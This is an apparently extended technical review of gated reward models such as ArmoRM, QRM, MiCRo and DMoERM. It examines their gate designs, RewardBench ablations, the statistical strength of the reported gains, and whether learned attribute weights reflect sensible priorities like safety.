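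Because the term applies to each prompt separately, it also discourages putting most of the weight on one head when that head is the best choice for the prompt. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different remedy, adapted from another 2026 model. Its model has 20 unnamed heads on the same 3-billion-parameter backbone, and its reward is a weighted sum of scores, as in ArmoRM. Three extra terms in the loss favour using few heads for any one pair, using the heads equally across the dataset, and having heads that behave differently from each other. One head can then get nearly all the weight on coding questions, for instance, provided that other heads get more of the weight on other prompts.

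Yifan Wang and colleagues adapted a model in which these terms act mainly on the gate weights. They apply the terms instead to each head's contribution to the comparison, which is the gate weight multiplied by the size of the gap. A head with a weight of 0.7 and a gap of 0.01 contributes 0.007, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a gap of 0.5 contributes 0.05, about seven times as much.

To test the difference, the team checked whether a head and the full model preferred the same response. In the earlier model, on the examples where a head had its largest gate weights, they agreed about 62% of the time on Reddit data and 88% on a larger preference dataset. In the new model, on the examples where a head made its largest contributions, they agreed 93% and 97% of the time. The comparison is almost bound to favour contributions, since a head that contributes a lot usually decides the total. Still,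 the 62% agreement shows that a head can have a large weight on a prompt without determining which response wins.

### Adding the user's criteria

A prompt often contains little information about the person who wrote it. A question about logging in to desktop software might come from an engineer who wants technical detail or from someone who wants simple steps. MiCRo therefore has a second training stage, which adds a description of what the user wants to the prompt. In one RPR example, the prompt is a request for a house layout in HTML and CSS, and the added context is a request for clear, easy-to-follow instructions. Shen and colleagues keep the heads fixed and retrain only the gate, using about 50 labelled pairs per attribute, or 250 in total for HelpSteer2 and 450 for RPR.

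This stage uses Hedge, an algorithm that keeps one weight for each of several experts and shrinks the weights of those with larger losses. For each labelled pair, it works as follows:

1. Compute each head's loss, L_k = −log p_k.
2. Multiply each current weight f_k by exp(−L_k / T), then divide by the total so that the results sum to one.
3. Train the gate to output these target weights when it gets the same prompt and context.

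The temperature T controls how sharply the targets favour the best head. Suppose two heads start with equal weights and give the chosen response probabilities of 0.80 and 0.75. With T at 1, the targets are 0.52 and 0.48. Shen and colleagues set T to 0.001 for HelpSteer2, which raises each probability to the power of 1,000, so the better head gets practically all the weight. The gate is then close to a classifier that predicts the best head for a given prompt and context. It learns graded weights mainly where the best head differs between similar examples.

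The paper's comparison table marks ArmoRM as lacking "Context Conditioning", even though ArmoRM's gate reads the prompt. "Context" here means information about the user, such as instructions, demographics or past interactions, and unlike MiCRo, ArmoRM has no second training stage for it. The paper isn't entirely consistent, since it also calls MiCRo's first stage context-aware when the weights there depend only on the prompt. ArmoRM's gate would be context-aware in that sense. Users could type their criteria into an ordinary prompt, and ArmoRM's gate would read them, though it might not respond usefully.

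MiCRo's test of personalisation is fairly easy in one respect, because the context added for HelpSteer2 nearly names the attribute being tested. The text for verbosity, for example, asks for "an expansive, detailed response". The gate mostly has to match a description to a suitable head, which is much simpler than working out a user's wishes from earlier conversations. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is partly synthetic and that real users often don't state their intent.

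### Choosing one specialist for each task

A gate can also select one reward model instead of blending scores. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024), published a few months before the ArmoRM paper, sorts inputs into five tasks: text creation, role-play, chitchat, objective knowledge questions, and subjective knowledge questions. Each task has its own reward model, and only the selected one runs.

Quan separates the tasks because of the kind of interference that Jacobs and colleagues described in 1991. In Quan's preliminary tests, a model trained only on role-play ranked 56.7% of the role-play test pairs correctly, while one trained on role-play, chitchat and text creation together ranked 52.0% correctly. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the other two tasks showed the same pattern.

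Quan trained the task gate on category labels and then froze it, so later training on preference pairs can't correct it if it sends a prompt to the wrong model. The gate also has to send every input to one of the five models, including the mathematics, coding and translation prompts that fit none of them. These and other miscellaneous prompts made up about 3% of the dataset.

Within each task, the model judges several capabilities. For text creation, they are conformity to the user's intent, expressiveness, readability, richness of content, and logic. Training has three phases:

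1. Quan fine-tuned a general reward model on 60% of the task's preference data.
2. For each capability, he trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes the behaviour of the task model. The labels came from Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot, which judged which response was better on that capability. It saw each pair twice, in both orders, and Quan kept only the pairs on which its answers agreed.
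3. A small network learned to combine the capability experts from the remaining 40% of the preference data, while everything else stayed frozen.

The last phase resembles ArmoRM's training, but it replaces the gate with a network that outputs the final reward directly. The network takes in the experts' internal representations of the response, from before the layer that would turn them into scores. This allows for interactions, such as rich content counting only when the text does what the user asked. But the network has no separate weight for each capability, so nobody can read off how much readability counted on a given prompt.

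The final reward also lies between 0 and 1, and Quan's loss has no scale like ArmoRM's β to make the predictions more confident. The design also takes a lot of compute to train. Even with a backbone of only 1.8 billion parameters, training the model for one task took about 80 hours on A100 graphics cards, roughly eight times as long as a single reward model of the same size.

### Gates that also take in the response

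Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MJ-VIDEO*, brought gating to reward models for video generation. They argue, for example, that coherence matters more for sports videos and safety more for cartoons. Their model scores a video on 28 criteria, grouped into five aspects: alignment with the instruction, safety, fineness of detail, coherence and consistency, and bias and fairness. One gate weights the five aspects, and another weights the criteria within each aspect:

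R = a_1 × C_1 + a_2 × C_2 + … + a_5 × C_5

C_i = the sum of w_t × s_t over the criteria in aspect i

Here a_i is the weight of an aspect, w_t is the weight of a criterion within its aspect, and s_t is the raw criterion score. Both gates use softmax, so the five aspect weights sum to one, as do the criterion weights within each aspect.

Unlike ArmoRM's gate, these gates use a hidden state that reflects both the instruction and the video. They can respond to features of the video that can't be predicted from the instruction, but two videos made from the same instruction can get different weights, so their ranking no longer depends only on the differences between their attribute scores. Suppose video A scores 0.8 on alignment and 0.4 on safety, while video B scores 0.6 and 0.3, so A is better on both. If A gets weights of 0.2 and 0.8, its reward is 0.48, and if B gets weights of 0.9 and 0.1,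 its reward is 0.57. The worse video gets the higher reward, which can't happen when both get the same non-negative weights. The gate in *PrefMoE* (2026), a reward model for sequences of states and actions, also takes the sequence being evaluated as input.

MJ-VIDEO trains the gates, the scores and the underlying video-language model together, on 4,336 pairs. In the first of three stages, it fits the weighted scores, w_t × s_t, to human ratings of each criterion. This fixes only the product, so a weight of 0.5 with a raw score of 2 fits a rating of 1 as well as a weight of 0.1 with a raw score of 10. If the fit were perfect, C_i would be the sum of the human ratings in that aspect, whatever the criterion weights were. Those weights are therefore weak evidence of which criteria matter.

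The second stage uses human preferences on each aspect. Tong and colleagues describe it as training the aspect gate, but the loss they give contains only the criterion scores, not the aspect weights. With the loss as written, the aspect gate gets its first direct training in the third stage, from overall preferences. The third stage also keeps the losses from the earlier stages, which helps keep the criterion scores tied to the human ratings.

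Training scores together doesn't require a gate. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains attribute scores and a single Bradley-Terry score on one shared backbone. It proposes three fixed rules for the final reward: the single score alone, the average of the attribute scores, or the average of both. In the paper's reinforcement-learning experiments, the single score did about as well alone as in combination with the attribute scores. The attribute ratings can thus improve the backbone during training even if the final reward ignores the attribute scores.

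The table compares the gated designs, with MiCRo's two stages listed separately because their gates have different inputs.

| Design | Input to the gate | What the gate combines | How the gate learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Prompt | 19 named attribute scores | Preference pairs, with the scores frozen |
| QRM | Prompt | 19 quantiles for each of the same attributes | Preference pairs, with the quantile layers frozen |
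| MiCRo, first stage | Prompt | Preference probabilities from unnamed heads | Preference pairs, together with the heads |
| MiCRo, second stage | Prompt and user's criteria | The same probabilities | Hedge targets from labelled pairs, with the heads frozen |
| Model of Yifan Wang and colleagues | Prompt | Scores from 20 unnamed heads | Preference pairs, together with the heads |
| DMoERM | Input, sorted by task | Nothing; it selects one of five task models | Task labels, then frozen |
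| MJ-VIDEO | Instruction and video | 28 named criteria in five aspects | Ratings and preferences, together with the scores and backbone |

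## Do prompt-dependent weights predict preferences better than fixed weights?

The cleanest way to test a gate is to replace it with one set of weights for every prompt, keep the attribute scores and training pairs the same, and see how much accuracy falls. Comparing a gated model with someone else's ungated model gives much weaker evidence, since the two usually also differ in backbone and training data. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues ran the cleaner test on ArmoRM, which scored 89.0 on RewardBench with the gate and 84.9 with fixed weights. This result appears in the November 2024 version of their paper but not in the first preprint.

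### What RewardBench measures

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains pairs of responses in which one is worse for a reason that someone can check, such as a bug in the code or a wrong fact. A fifth category, Prior Sets, comes from older preference datasets.

| Category | Pairs | Chosen response against rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Mostly a stronger chatbot's answer against a weaker one's |
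| Chat Hard | 456 | Mostly an answer that follows the instruction against one that looks good but misses it |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful answer (490 pairs), or an answer against a needless refusal (250 pairs) |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code against code with a bug (984 pairs), or a correct solution to a maths problem against a wrong one (447 pairs) |
| Prior Sets | About 17,200 | Labels from four older datasets |

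A model that guesses gets 50%. Within Reasoning, maths and code count equally, so each maths pair has about 2.2 times the influence of a code pair. Prior Sets counts half as much as the other categories:

overall score = (Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + 0.5 × Prior Sets) / 4.5

Many later comparisons leave out Prior Sets and average the other four categories, which raises ArmoRM's overall score from 89.0 to 90.8. As a result, overall scores from different papers are often not comparable.

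The labels in the four main categories mostly reflect which answer is correct, safe or on topic. Prior Sets tests human preferences more directly, but its labels are noisy. For two of its sources, Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy at 60 to 70% because annotators disagree.

### Where ArmoRM's gain comes from

For the fixed version, Haoxiang Wang and colleagues learned one coefficient per attribute in the same setup as the gate, with the same 19 scores and verbosity correction. The last column of the table shows each category's contribution to the overall score, calculated by dividing its difference by 4.5, or by 9 for Prior Sets.

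| Category | Fixed weights | Gate | Difference | Effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 | −2.5 | −0.56 |
| Chat Hard | 62.3 | 76.8 | +14.5 | +3.22 |
| Safety | 90.2 | 92.2 | +2.0 | +0.44 |
| Reasoning | 92.5 | 97.3 | +4.8 | +1.07 |
| Prior Sets | 75.3 | 74.3 | −1.0 | −0.11 |
| Overall | 84.9 | 89.0 | +4.1 | +4.07 |

Chat Hard accounts for 3.22 points of the 4.07-point net gain, or about four fifths. Reasoning adds about a quarter of the net gain and Safety about a tenth, while losses on Chat and Prior Sets subtract a sixth.

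The main reason to want a gate was safety on risky prompts, but gating raised Safety accuracy by only 2 points, or about 15 of the 740 pairs. The model with fixed weights already ranked 90.2% of these pairs correctly, which fits the objection that the attribute scores themselves adapt to the prompt. The paper doesn't break down the Safety results, so the 15 pairs could be dangerous requests where the gated model now scores the refusal higher, or harmless ones where it no longer does.

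In Chat Hard, 319 of the 456 pairs come from adversarial parts of LLMBar, a dataset built to fool AI judges. The rejected response is often polished but answers a slightly different question. A gate could help by moving weight from general quality to instruction following. LLMBar is not among the ten datasets used to train the gate, so what the gate learned carried over to a kind of pair it had not seen in training. This is the best evidence in the ablation that the gate is useful.

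The gate didn't help on Prior Sets, the category whose labels are closest to everyday human preference, even though it was trained partly on pairs from HH-RLHF and SHP, the sources of two of the category's four datasets. The one-point loss may be noise. One of the four datasets has only 221 pairs but counts for a quarter of the category score, so nine different answers there would account for the whole point.

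The ablation also shows that the attribute scores add little without the gate. The Bradley-Terry model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone scored 83.6 overall. Combining the 19 attribute scores with fixed weights raised this by only 1.3 points, and the gate added another 4.1. On Chat Hard, the fixed-weight version scored 62.3, below the original model's 65.1. Splitting the reward into attributes and recombining them with fixed weights apparently lost some information the backbone already had, so part of the gate's 14.5-point gain on Chat Hard comes from recovering that loss.

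### Could the difference be chance?

Haoxiang Wang and colleagues report one result for each version, with no repeated runs or error bars. Readers can still do a partial check by converting the percentages into numbers of pairs.

On Chat Hard, the fixed version ranked 284 pairs correctly and the gated version ranked 350. The evidence for the gate is weakest if the two versions never failed on the same pair. The gate would then have corrected all 172 of the fixed version's errors and made 106 new ones. Even in that case, if each of the 278 changes were equally likely to be a correction or a new error, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 10,000 times. The choice of test pairs is therefore very unlikely to explain the gain.

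The improvement on safety is less clear. The fixed version made about 73 errors and the gated version about 58. If the two versions shared no errors, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in five. If all 58 of the gated version's errors were also made by the fixed version, the gate would have corrected 15 errors without adding any, and the difference would be unlikely to be chance. Only the results for individual pairs could show how many errors the two versions shared.

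The loss on Chat is better supported than the gain on Safety, although it amounts to only nine pairs. The fixed version made 2 errors and the gated version made 11. If the two versions were equally accurate and shared no errors, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 2%, and any shared errors would make that probability lower.

These calculations account only for chance in which pairs the benchmark includes. Training for this kind of network normally starts from random values, so a second gate trained on the same data could score differently. Repeating the training would have taken only minutes per run.

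### How strong is the fixed baseline?

The paper doesn't specify whether the fixed weights had to be non-negative. The phrase "in the same setup" suggests that they might have been, but the paper also describes them simply as a linear combination of the 19 attributes. If negative weights were allowed, the fixed version did worse even though it could use them and the gate couldn't, which makes the result more impressive. If they weren't, allowing them might close some of the gap.

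The training and test prompts also differ. The fixed weights suit the training pairs as a whole, but RewardBench has far more code and more trick questions. Fixed weights learned on a mix closer to RewardBench's might score well above 84.9. The gate can adjust to a new mix because it sets weights for each prompt, which is an advantage in practice, but the adjustment may be coarse. If the gate outputs nearly the same weights for every coding prompt and nearly the same weights for every chat prompt, a handful of fixed weightings, one per prompt type, would do as well.

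A simple way to separate these explanations is to average the gate's weights over all the prompts in a category, use that average for every pair in the category, and measure accuracy again. If accuracy stays at 76.8% on Chat Hard, the gate's variation from one prompt to the next does not improve accuracy there. Averaging over the whole benchmark instead would show whether the gate needs to vary at all. The gain on Chat Hard and the loss on Chat are at least consistent with a general shift away from polished answers, which different fixed weights could reproduce.

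The fixed version also learns only 19 weights, while the gate has millions of parameters. For some purposes, a fairer comparison would be an ordinary single-score layer with no gate or attributes, trained on the same pairs with 4,096 weights on the same frozen hidden states. The original Bradley-Terry model is not quite this baseline, because it was trained on different data. Without that baseline, the ablation shows that the gate combines these 19 scores better than fixed weights do, but not that combining attribute scores with a gate is the best use of the pairs.

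### Maths pairs from the same source

One of the gate's training datasets comes from the same source as part of the benchmark. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues used 80,000 pairs from the second phase of PRM800K, a collection of maths solutions with human labels on each step. Lambert and colleagues also built RewardBench's 447 maths pairs from PRM800K. According to *AceMath* (2024), a paper on a family of maths models, these test problems belong to MATH500, a set of 500 problems. If none of the 80,000 training pairs uses a problem from that set, the gate wasn't trained directly on the test problems, but the ArmoRM paper doesn't mention checking for this overlap.

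The fixed weights were trained on the same pairs, so overlap gives the gate an advantage only if the gate can make more use of it. The fixed version has only 19 numbers, so it can store almost nothing about particular problems. The gate can at least detect that a prompt is a competition maths problem and apply weights that worked on such problems in training.

In RewardBench's maths pairs, a person wrote the correct solution and GPT-4 wrote the wrong one, so the two differ in style as well as correctness. *AceMath* notes that human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed, and suggests that this may partly explain why reward models score above 95% on these pairs. On RewardMATH, which replaces the human solution with a GPT-4 rewrite and adds eight more wrong answers, most models score around 30% or lower. The fall is large, although the scores are not directly comparable because guessing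 gives 10% on RewardMATH and 50% on RewardBench.

An invented example shows how a gate could exploit the difference in style. Suppose a wrong GPT-4 solution looks more thorough than a correct human one, so its weighted average of raw attribute scores is 0.05 higher. It also scores 0.30 higher on verbosity. If the effective coefficient on verbosity is −0.10, the verbosity penalty reduces the wrong solution's lead by 0.03, and it still ranks first by 0.02. If the gate moves weight to attributes with a larger verbosity deduction, so that the coefficient becomes −0.30, the reduction is 0.09 and the correct solution ranks first by 0.04. The ranking is now right, but the model is no better at judging mathematics. Fixed weights could also give a coefficient of −0.30, but they would then penalise length just as heavily on chat prompts, where the longer answer may be better, whereas the gate can limit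 the larger penalty to prompts where it helps.

The same opportunity exists wherever the prompt type predicts the style of the chosen answer. It is smaller for code, because the rejected response is the same kind of program with a bug. If the Reasoning gain came from code, style can't explain much of it, but the paper reports only the combined figure. Even without any of the Reasoning gain, the gate would still be 3.0 points ahead overall.

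### Two gated models compared

Dorka compared the Quantile Reward Model (QRM) with ArmoRM on RewardBench. Both models use the same backbone and a gate that takes the prompt as input, so the comparison tests the quantiles rather than the gate.

| Model | Overall, without Prior Sets | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 90.8 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| QRM | 91.2 | 97.2 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 98.0 |

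QRM's overall lead of 0.4 points is small. QRM gains about eight pairs on Chat Hard but trails by 1.1 points on Safety, which is also about eight pairs. Differences of this size could easily come from chance.

QRM's lead over some models looks larger in Dorka's table than it is, because the overall scores for QRM and ArmoRM leave out Prior Sets, while those for the Bradley-Terry model, the 70B HelpSteer2 model and two GPT-4 judges include it. Averaging only the four main categories raises the Bradley-Terry model's score from 83.6 to 84.7 and reduces QRM's lead over it from 7.6 points to 6.5. The same change raises the score of the 70B HelpSteer2 model, which uses fixed weights, from 86.3 to 88.8 and reduces QRM's lead from 4.9 points to 2.4.

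### Tests of the gate in other designs

Shen and colleagues compared MiCRo with a static mixture, which has the same kind of unnamed scoring heads but gives them the same weights on every prompt. They first tested the heads without a gate, using the most accurate head for each attribute in the test data. The best heads trained with a prompt-dependent gate were 5.5% more accurate, in relative terms, than the static mixture's best heads on RPR, the dataset with a criterion for each pair, and 1.1% more accurate on HelpSteer2. Because the test didn't use a gate, the gain comes from how the gate shaped the heads during training. Picking the best head on the test data inflates the results for both models.

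The second test covers the full system, in which the gate also receives a description of what the user wants. The table shows average accuracy across the attributes, in per cent. The single-score model is a baseline trained on the same pairs with the same frozen backbone. The ArmoRM paper doesn't include this kind of baseline.

| Setting | Single score | Static mixture | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
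| 3B backbone, trained and tested on HelpSteer2 | 76.3 | 76.0 | 78.3 |
| 3B backbone, trained on HelpSteer2, tested on RPR | 77.5 | 78.4 | 81.3 |
| 3B backbone, trained on a large mixed dataset, tested on RPR | 80.0 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| 3B backbone, trained and tested on RPR | 65.9 | 78.4 | 82.2 |
| 8B backbone, tested on HelpSteer | 74.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| 8B backbone, tested on RPR | 62.2 | 60.6 | 84.4 |

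MiCRo scores highest in every row, usually 1 to 4 points above the static mixture. With the 8B backbone, Shen and colleagues report standard deviations over five runs of 0.3 points on HelpSteer and 0.8 on RPR, so the smallest lead, 0.7 points on HelpSteer, exceeds the usual variation between MiCRo runs. The static mixture is no better than the single score in half the rows. As with ArmoRM, splitting the reward into parts and recombining them with fixed weights helps little.

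The comparison is biased towards MiCRo, though, because its gate trained on extra labelled pairs while the static mixture kept its original weights. The test also almost guarantees that fixed weights will do badly. In HelpSteer2, the same two responses can appear once with the more correct one as chosen and once with the more detailed one as chosen. When these are different responses, a model that ranks them without using the user's criteria must get one of the two pairs wrong. So the large gap on RPR with the 8B backbone mostly shows that it helps to know what the user asked for, and it is weak evidence about ordinary prompts, where users don't state a criterion.

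The 3B static mixture's accuracy of 78.4% when trained on RPR is also doubtful. It is probably a copy of the result for training on HelpSteer2, because the two models have identical accuracies on all nine RPR attributes, to four decimal places, which is very unlikely with different training data. The 8B static mixture did far worse on RPR, at 60.6%, so MiCRo's true lead in the 3B row could be much larger.

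On RewardBench, Shen and colleagues compared MiCRo only with a single-score model. MiCRo averaged 88.7 over the four main categories, and the single-score model averaged 87.4. MiCRo scored 6.1 points higher on Chat Hard and 1.3 higher on Reasoning, but 2.0 lower on Chat, and the Safety scores were within 0.1 of each other. ArmoRM's ablation shows nearly the same pattern: most of the improvement came from Chat Hard, Chat got worse, and Safety changed little or not at all. The pattern is probably not an accident of one training run, because the two models have different heads and training data.

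Quan tested DMoERM, which sends each prompt to one of five task models, on his own mostly Chinese preference data. It beat a single reward model, three ways of combining several reward models, and GPT-4 as a judge by 6 to 8 percentage points. A version without the task gate did worse than the full model but still clearly beat these baselines, so the gate accounts for only part of the improvement. On role-play, test accuracy rose from 56% after general training for that task to 68% after training the network that combines the capability experts. That network applies the same function to every role-play prompt, so the 12-point rise came from training on separate capabilities and combining them, not from switching task models between prompts.

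### Do gated models lead the rankings?

A gate can improve a reward model without making it the best available. ArmoRM ranked first among the open models that Lambert and colleagues listed in the RewardBench paper, 3.3 points ahead of the next one. But NVIDIA's 340B model, which has fixed weights, scored 89.3 on the same scale, slightly above ArmoRM's 89.0. On Chat Hard, it scored 87.1, 10 points above ArmoRM, and NVIDIA's 70B model scored 80.3. These results show that a model can do well on Chat Hard without a gate, but not that fixed weights are preferable, because both NVIDIA models have far larger backbones than ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters.

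RewardBench has since become less reliable as a ranking. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when developers used the reward models in training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which came from real chatbot users and were previously unreleased. For most prompts, the model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The categories are factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties (prompts with several equally good answers).

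Leading models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two versions agree less closely for other developers' models than for their own, which they consider a possible sign that developers had tuned models to the first version. This possible tuning is a reason to discount ArmoRM's high rank in 2024. It matters less for the ablation, which compared both versions of ArmoRM on the same benchmark, but ArmoRM's developers could still have chosen the gate's design or training data with RewardBench in mind.

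The new maths category would be a good place to repeat the ablation, because language models wrote both the correct and the incorrect solutions. This removes the contrast between terse human solutions and wordy GPT-4 ones. If the gated ArmoRM still outperformed the fixed version there, matching the style of the answer would no longer be a likely explanation for its lead.

The table shows five of the models that Malik and colleagues tested. The Skywork models output a single score and have no gate.

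| Model | Average | Precise instruction following | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 95.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 40.3 | 70.5 | 94.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 75.3 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 96.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 93.3 |

The best of the 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list is a single-score model with 8 billion parameters. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a larger version of Dorka's gated design, is eighth, 7.4 points behind. It scores 0.9 and 1.4 points higher than the two Skywork models with the same base model. This suggests that the design may help a little, but the lead can't all be attributed to the gate, because QRM also predicts quantiles and the training data may differ.

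ArmoRM isn't on the list, where the lowest average is 72.5. Either it scored below that or Malik and colleagues didn't test it, so it can't be counted among the leaders on the newer benchmark. Both versions of RewardBench remain in use, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a paper on AI judges that follow written guidance, tests on both. ArmoRM's score of 89.0 on the first version therefore still appears beside much newer results, and readers can easily mistake it for a current ranking.

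Training data and base models seem to matter more than gates. The two Skywork models based on Llama 3.1 8B are 11 points apart, although neither has a gate. In controlled experiments, Malik and colleagues found that combining two preference datasets beat using either one alone with every base model they tried. On maths, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B outperformed Llama-based ones ten times larger, apparently because Qwen is strong at maths. These differences were measured on a harder benchmark than ArmoRM's 4.1 points, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

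## Do the learned weights follow sensible priorities, such as safety on risky prompts?

The ArmoRM paper reports no gate weights for real prompts, but the model card contains one example. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues drew a random prompt from HelpSteer's validation data, the request for synonyms of "beautiful". They then printed the three effective coefficients with the largest magnitudes:

| Attribute | Effective coefficient |
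|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.199 |
| Verbosity | −0.109 |
| Instruction following | 0.079 |

Code complexity gets the largest weight, although the prompt has nothing to do with programming. ArmoRM learned this score from CodeUltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers to coding tasks. The weight is nearly four times the 0.053 that each of the 19 attributes would get if all were weighted equally.

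The effective coefficient equals the gate weight for every attribute except verbosity. Code complexity and instruction following together have 0.278 of the total weight, and the other 17 attributes share the remaining 0.722. Apart from verbosity, none of those 17 can have a weight above 0.079, or it would have appeared in the list. This limit is unsurprising for safety, which hardly matters for a question about vocabulary, but more surprising for the two helpfulness scores.

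The negative coefficient is the combined effect of the verbosity correction, which subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from the other attribute scores. If verbosity has no gate weight, the average deduction on this prompt is 0.109 times the verbosity score. The response's predicted verbosity is about 0.36 on the rescaled range, so verbosity lowers its reward by about 0.04. The developers fixed the deductions before they trained the gate, so the minus sign is not evidence that the gate learned to penalise length.

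One HelpSteer prompt can't show what the gate does on average, but this example does show that the code complexity score can get the largest weight on a prompt without any code. It's unclear what that score measures on a list of synonyms, because it was trained only on ratings of code. It may measure something useful, such as simplicity, or it may offset an error in another score.

The model card's code also scores a one-line refusal and a longer list with an introduction as answers to the same prompt. All three answers get the same gate weights. If their code-complexity scores are nearly equal, the coefficient of 0.199 adds almost the same amount to each reward and has little effect on which answer scores highest.

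### A large weight can have little influence

An attribute affects the ranking of two responses through its weight multiplied by its gap. A weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how widely the gaps vary, which the standard deviation measures. In this invented example, coherence has three times the weight of safety but only half the influence:

| Attribute | Gate weight | Standard deviation of gaps | Weight × standard deviation |
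|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Safety | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Changing the units of an attribute's score can change its weight without changing its influence on the rankings. Suppose a model gives helpfulness and safety weights of 0.5 each, and its developers then switch the safety scale from 0–1 to 0–10. To keep every ranking the same, the safety weight has to shrink to a tenth of the helpfulness weight. After rescaling so that the weights sum to one, helpfulness has 0.91 and safety has 0.09. Safety affects the rankings as much as before, but anyone who looked only at the weights would conclude that it had little influence.

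ArmoRM's rescaled ratings have the same range, but their spread differs. Safety ratings are either 0 or 1, so if half the responses are safe, the standard deviation is 0.5. HelpSteer's ratings have five levels, and a standard deviation of one level is 0.2 after rescaling. If the linear layer predicts both kinds of rating equally well, safety would have roughly 2.5 times the influence of a HelpSteer attribute with the same gate weight. A modest safety weight might therefore be enough on risky prompts.

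Yifan Wang and colleagues also compared three ways of picking a head's examples within a single model, again checking how often the head and the full model preferred the same response. They then removed the head and counted how often the full model's preference changed. These are the results on Reddit data:

| How the examples were picked | Head agrees with full model | Removing the head changes the result |
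|---|---|---|
| Largest gate weights | 77.9% | 8.3% |
| Largest gaps | 85.6% | 7.5% |
| Largest weight × gap | 93.4% | 7.9% |

The gate weight is a worse guide to agreement with the full model than either the gap or the product. But agreement is a weak test of influence, because a head can agree with the full model without affecting the result. Removing a head is a stricter test, and on that test the gate weight does as well as the product. The training may also have favoured the product, since this model's extra loss terms act on it directly.

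In every row, removing a head changed few preferences. Even on examples chosen because the head seemed important, more than 90% of preferences stayed the same. On the larger of the paper's two datasets, where agreement reached 97%, removing the head changed only 1.3% of the results. The other heads usually favoured the same response by enough to decide the comparison.

### Different weights can produce the same rankings

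When attributes overlap, the training data may not determine how the gate should divide weight between them. Suppose the gap between the two responses in every pair were the same on HelpSteer's helpfulness score as on UltraFeedback's. A gate that put 0.4 on the first score and nothing on the second would have the same loss and rank every pair the same way as a gate that did the reverse. Someone who checked only the HelpSteer weight could find 0.4 in one gate and zero in the other.

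The same applies when one score is a combination of others. If UltraFeedback's overall score were exactly the average of its four other scores, a weight of 0.4 on the overall score would have the same effect as a weight of 0.1 on each of the four. The weight on truthfulness could then be zero or 0.1, depending on which of these the model learned, with no difference in the model's behaviour.

ArmoRM's attributes probably overlap a good deal. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues found that most of them correlate strongly with verbosity, and so they tend to correlate with one another. The verbosity correction reduces that part of the overlap, but not the part that comes from general quality, such as a good answer being both more correct and more helpful. Shen and colleagues found that one head in MiCRo was sometimes the most accurate on several attributes, and they suggest that the attributes themselves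 may be correlated.

*reward-lens* provides a rough measurement for ArmoRM by comparing the directions in the model's hidden states that correspond to four quality dimensions. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Moving weight between two dimensions with a similarity of 0.95 would change few rankings because their directions are nearly the same, but the choice of weights could matter a lot at 0.34.

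When two attributes are exact duplicates, the gate's random starting values help decide which one ends up with the weight. The gradient on each logit is proportional to the attribute's current weight, so if both duplicates are useful, the one that starts slightly ahead tends to move further ahead. A second training run could reverse their order. Adding the weights of similar attributes is safer than reading them one at a time, because the sum stays the same however the gate divides it.

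Other attributes might substitute for safety. On a dangerous request, a refusal could score higher than a compliant answer on both safety and UltraFeedback's overall score, if GPT-4 gave harmful answers lower overall scores. The refusal could then rank first even if the gate put very little weight on safety. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 models did well in RewardBench's Safety category without any safety attribute. A model with a low safety weight on risky prompts may therefore still favor safe responses.

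Comparing ArmoRM's gate with that of the Quantile Reward Model (QRM), which has the same backbone and attributes, could show how much the weights can vary. Dorka trained QRM's gate on the same ten preference datasets, but with a lower learning rate and for three passes through the data instead of about ten. If the two gates, which have similar accuracy, assigned very different safety weights to the same prompts, neither set could be taken as the right one. Dorka reports no gate weights, but both models are public, so anyone could compare them. Small differences in weights would mean little, because QRM predicts quantiles and its attribute scores therefore differ slightly from ArmoRM's.

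### The gate may recognise datasets instead of risk

The loss that trains the gate rewards only correct predictions of which response is labelled as chosen. The gate could therefore learn which training dataset a prompt resembles and apply the weights that best fit that dataset's labels, even if those weights don't reflect what the prompt needs. Nobody appears to have tested this on ArmoRM.

The gate could plausibly learn to tell datasets apart without learning to recognise danger in general, because ArmoRM's ten datasets are easy to distinguish. One consists of competition maths, another of Reddit posts, and a third of coding tasks. Their labels also come from different sources, including crowdworkers, Reddit votes and GPT-4. If the labels in one dataset favour the safer response and those in another favour the more detailed one, the gate could reduce its loss on both by learning a separate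 setting for each style of prompt.

A gate that sets weights by which dataset a prompt resembles, rather than by its risk, would still look sensible on prompts like those in the training data. Most dangerous requests there come from safety datasets, so they would get a high safety weight anyway. The weights could be wrong when a prompt's style doesn't match its risk. A dangerous request written as a programming exercise might get the weights for code, while a harmless question in the style of a safety dataset might get a high safety weight.

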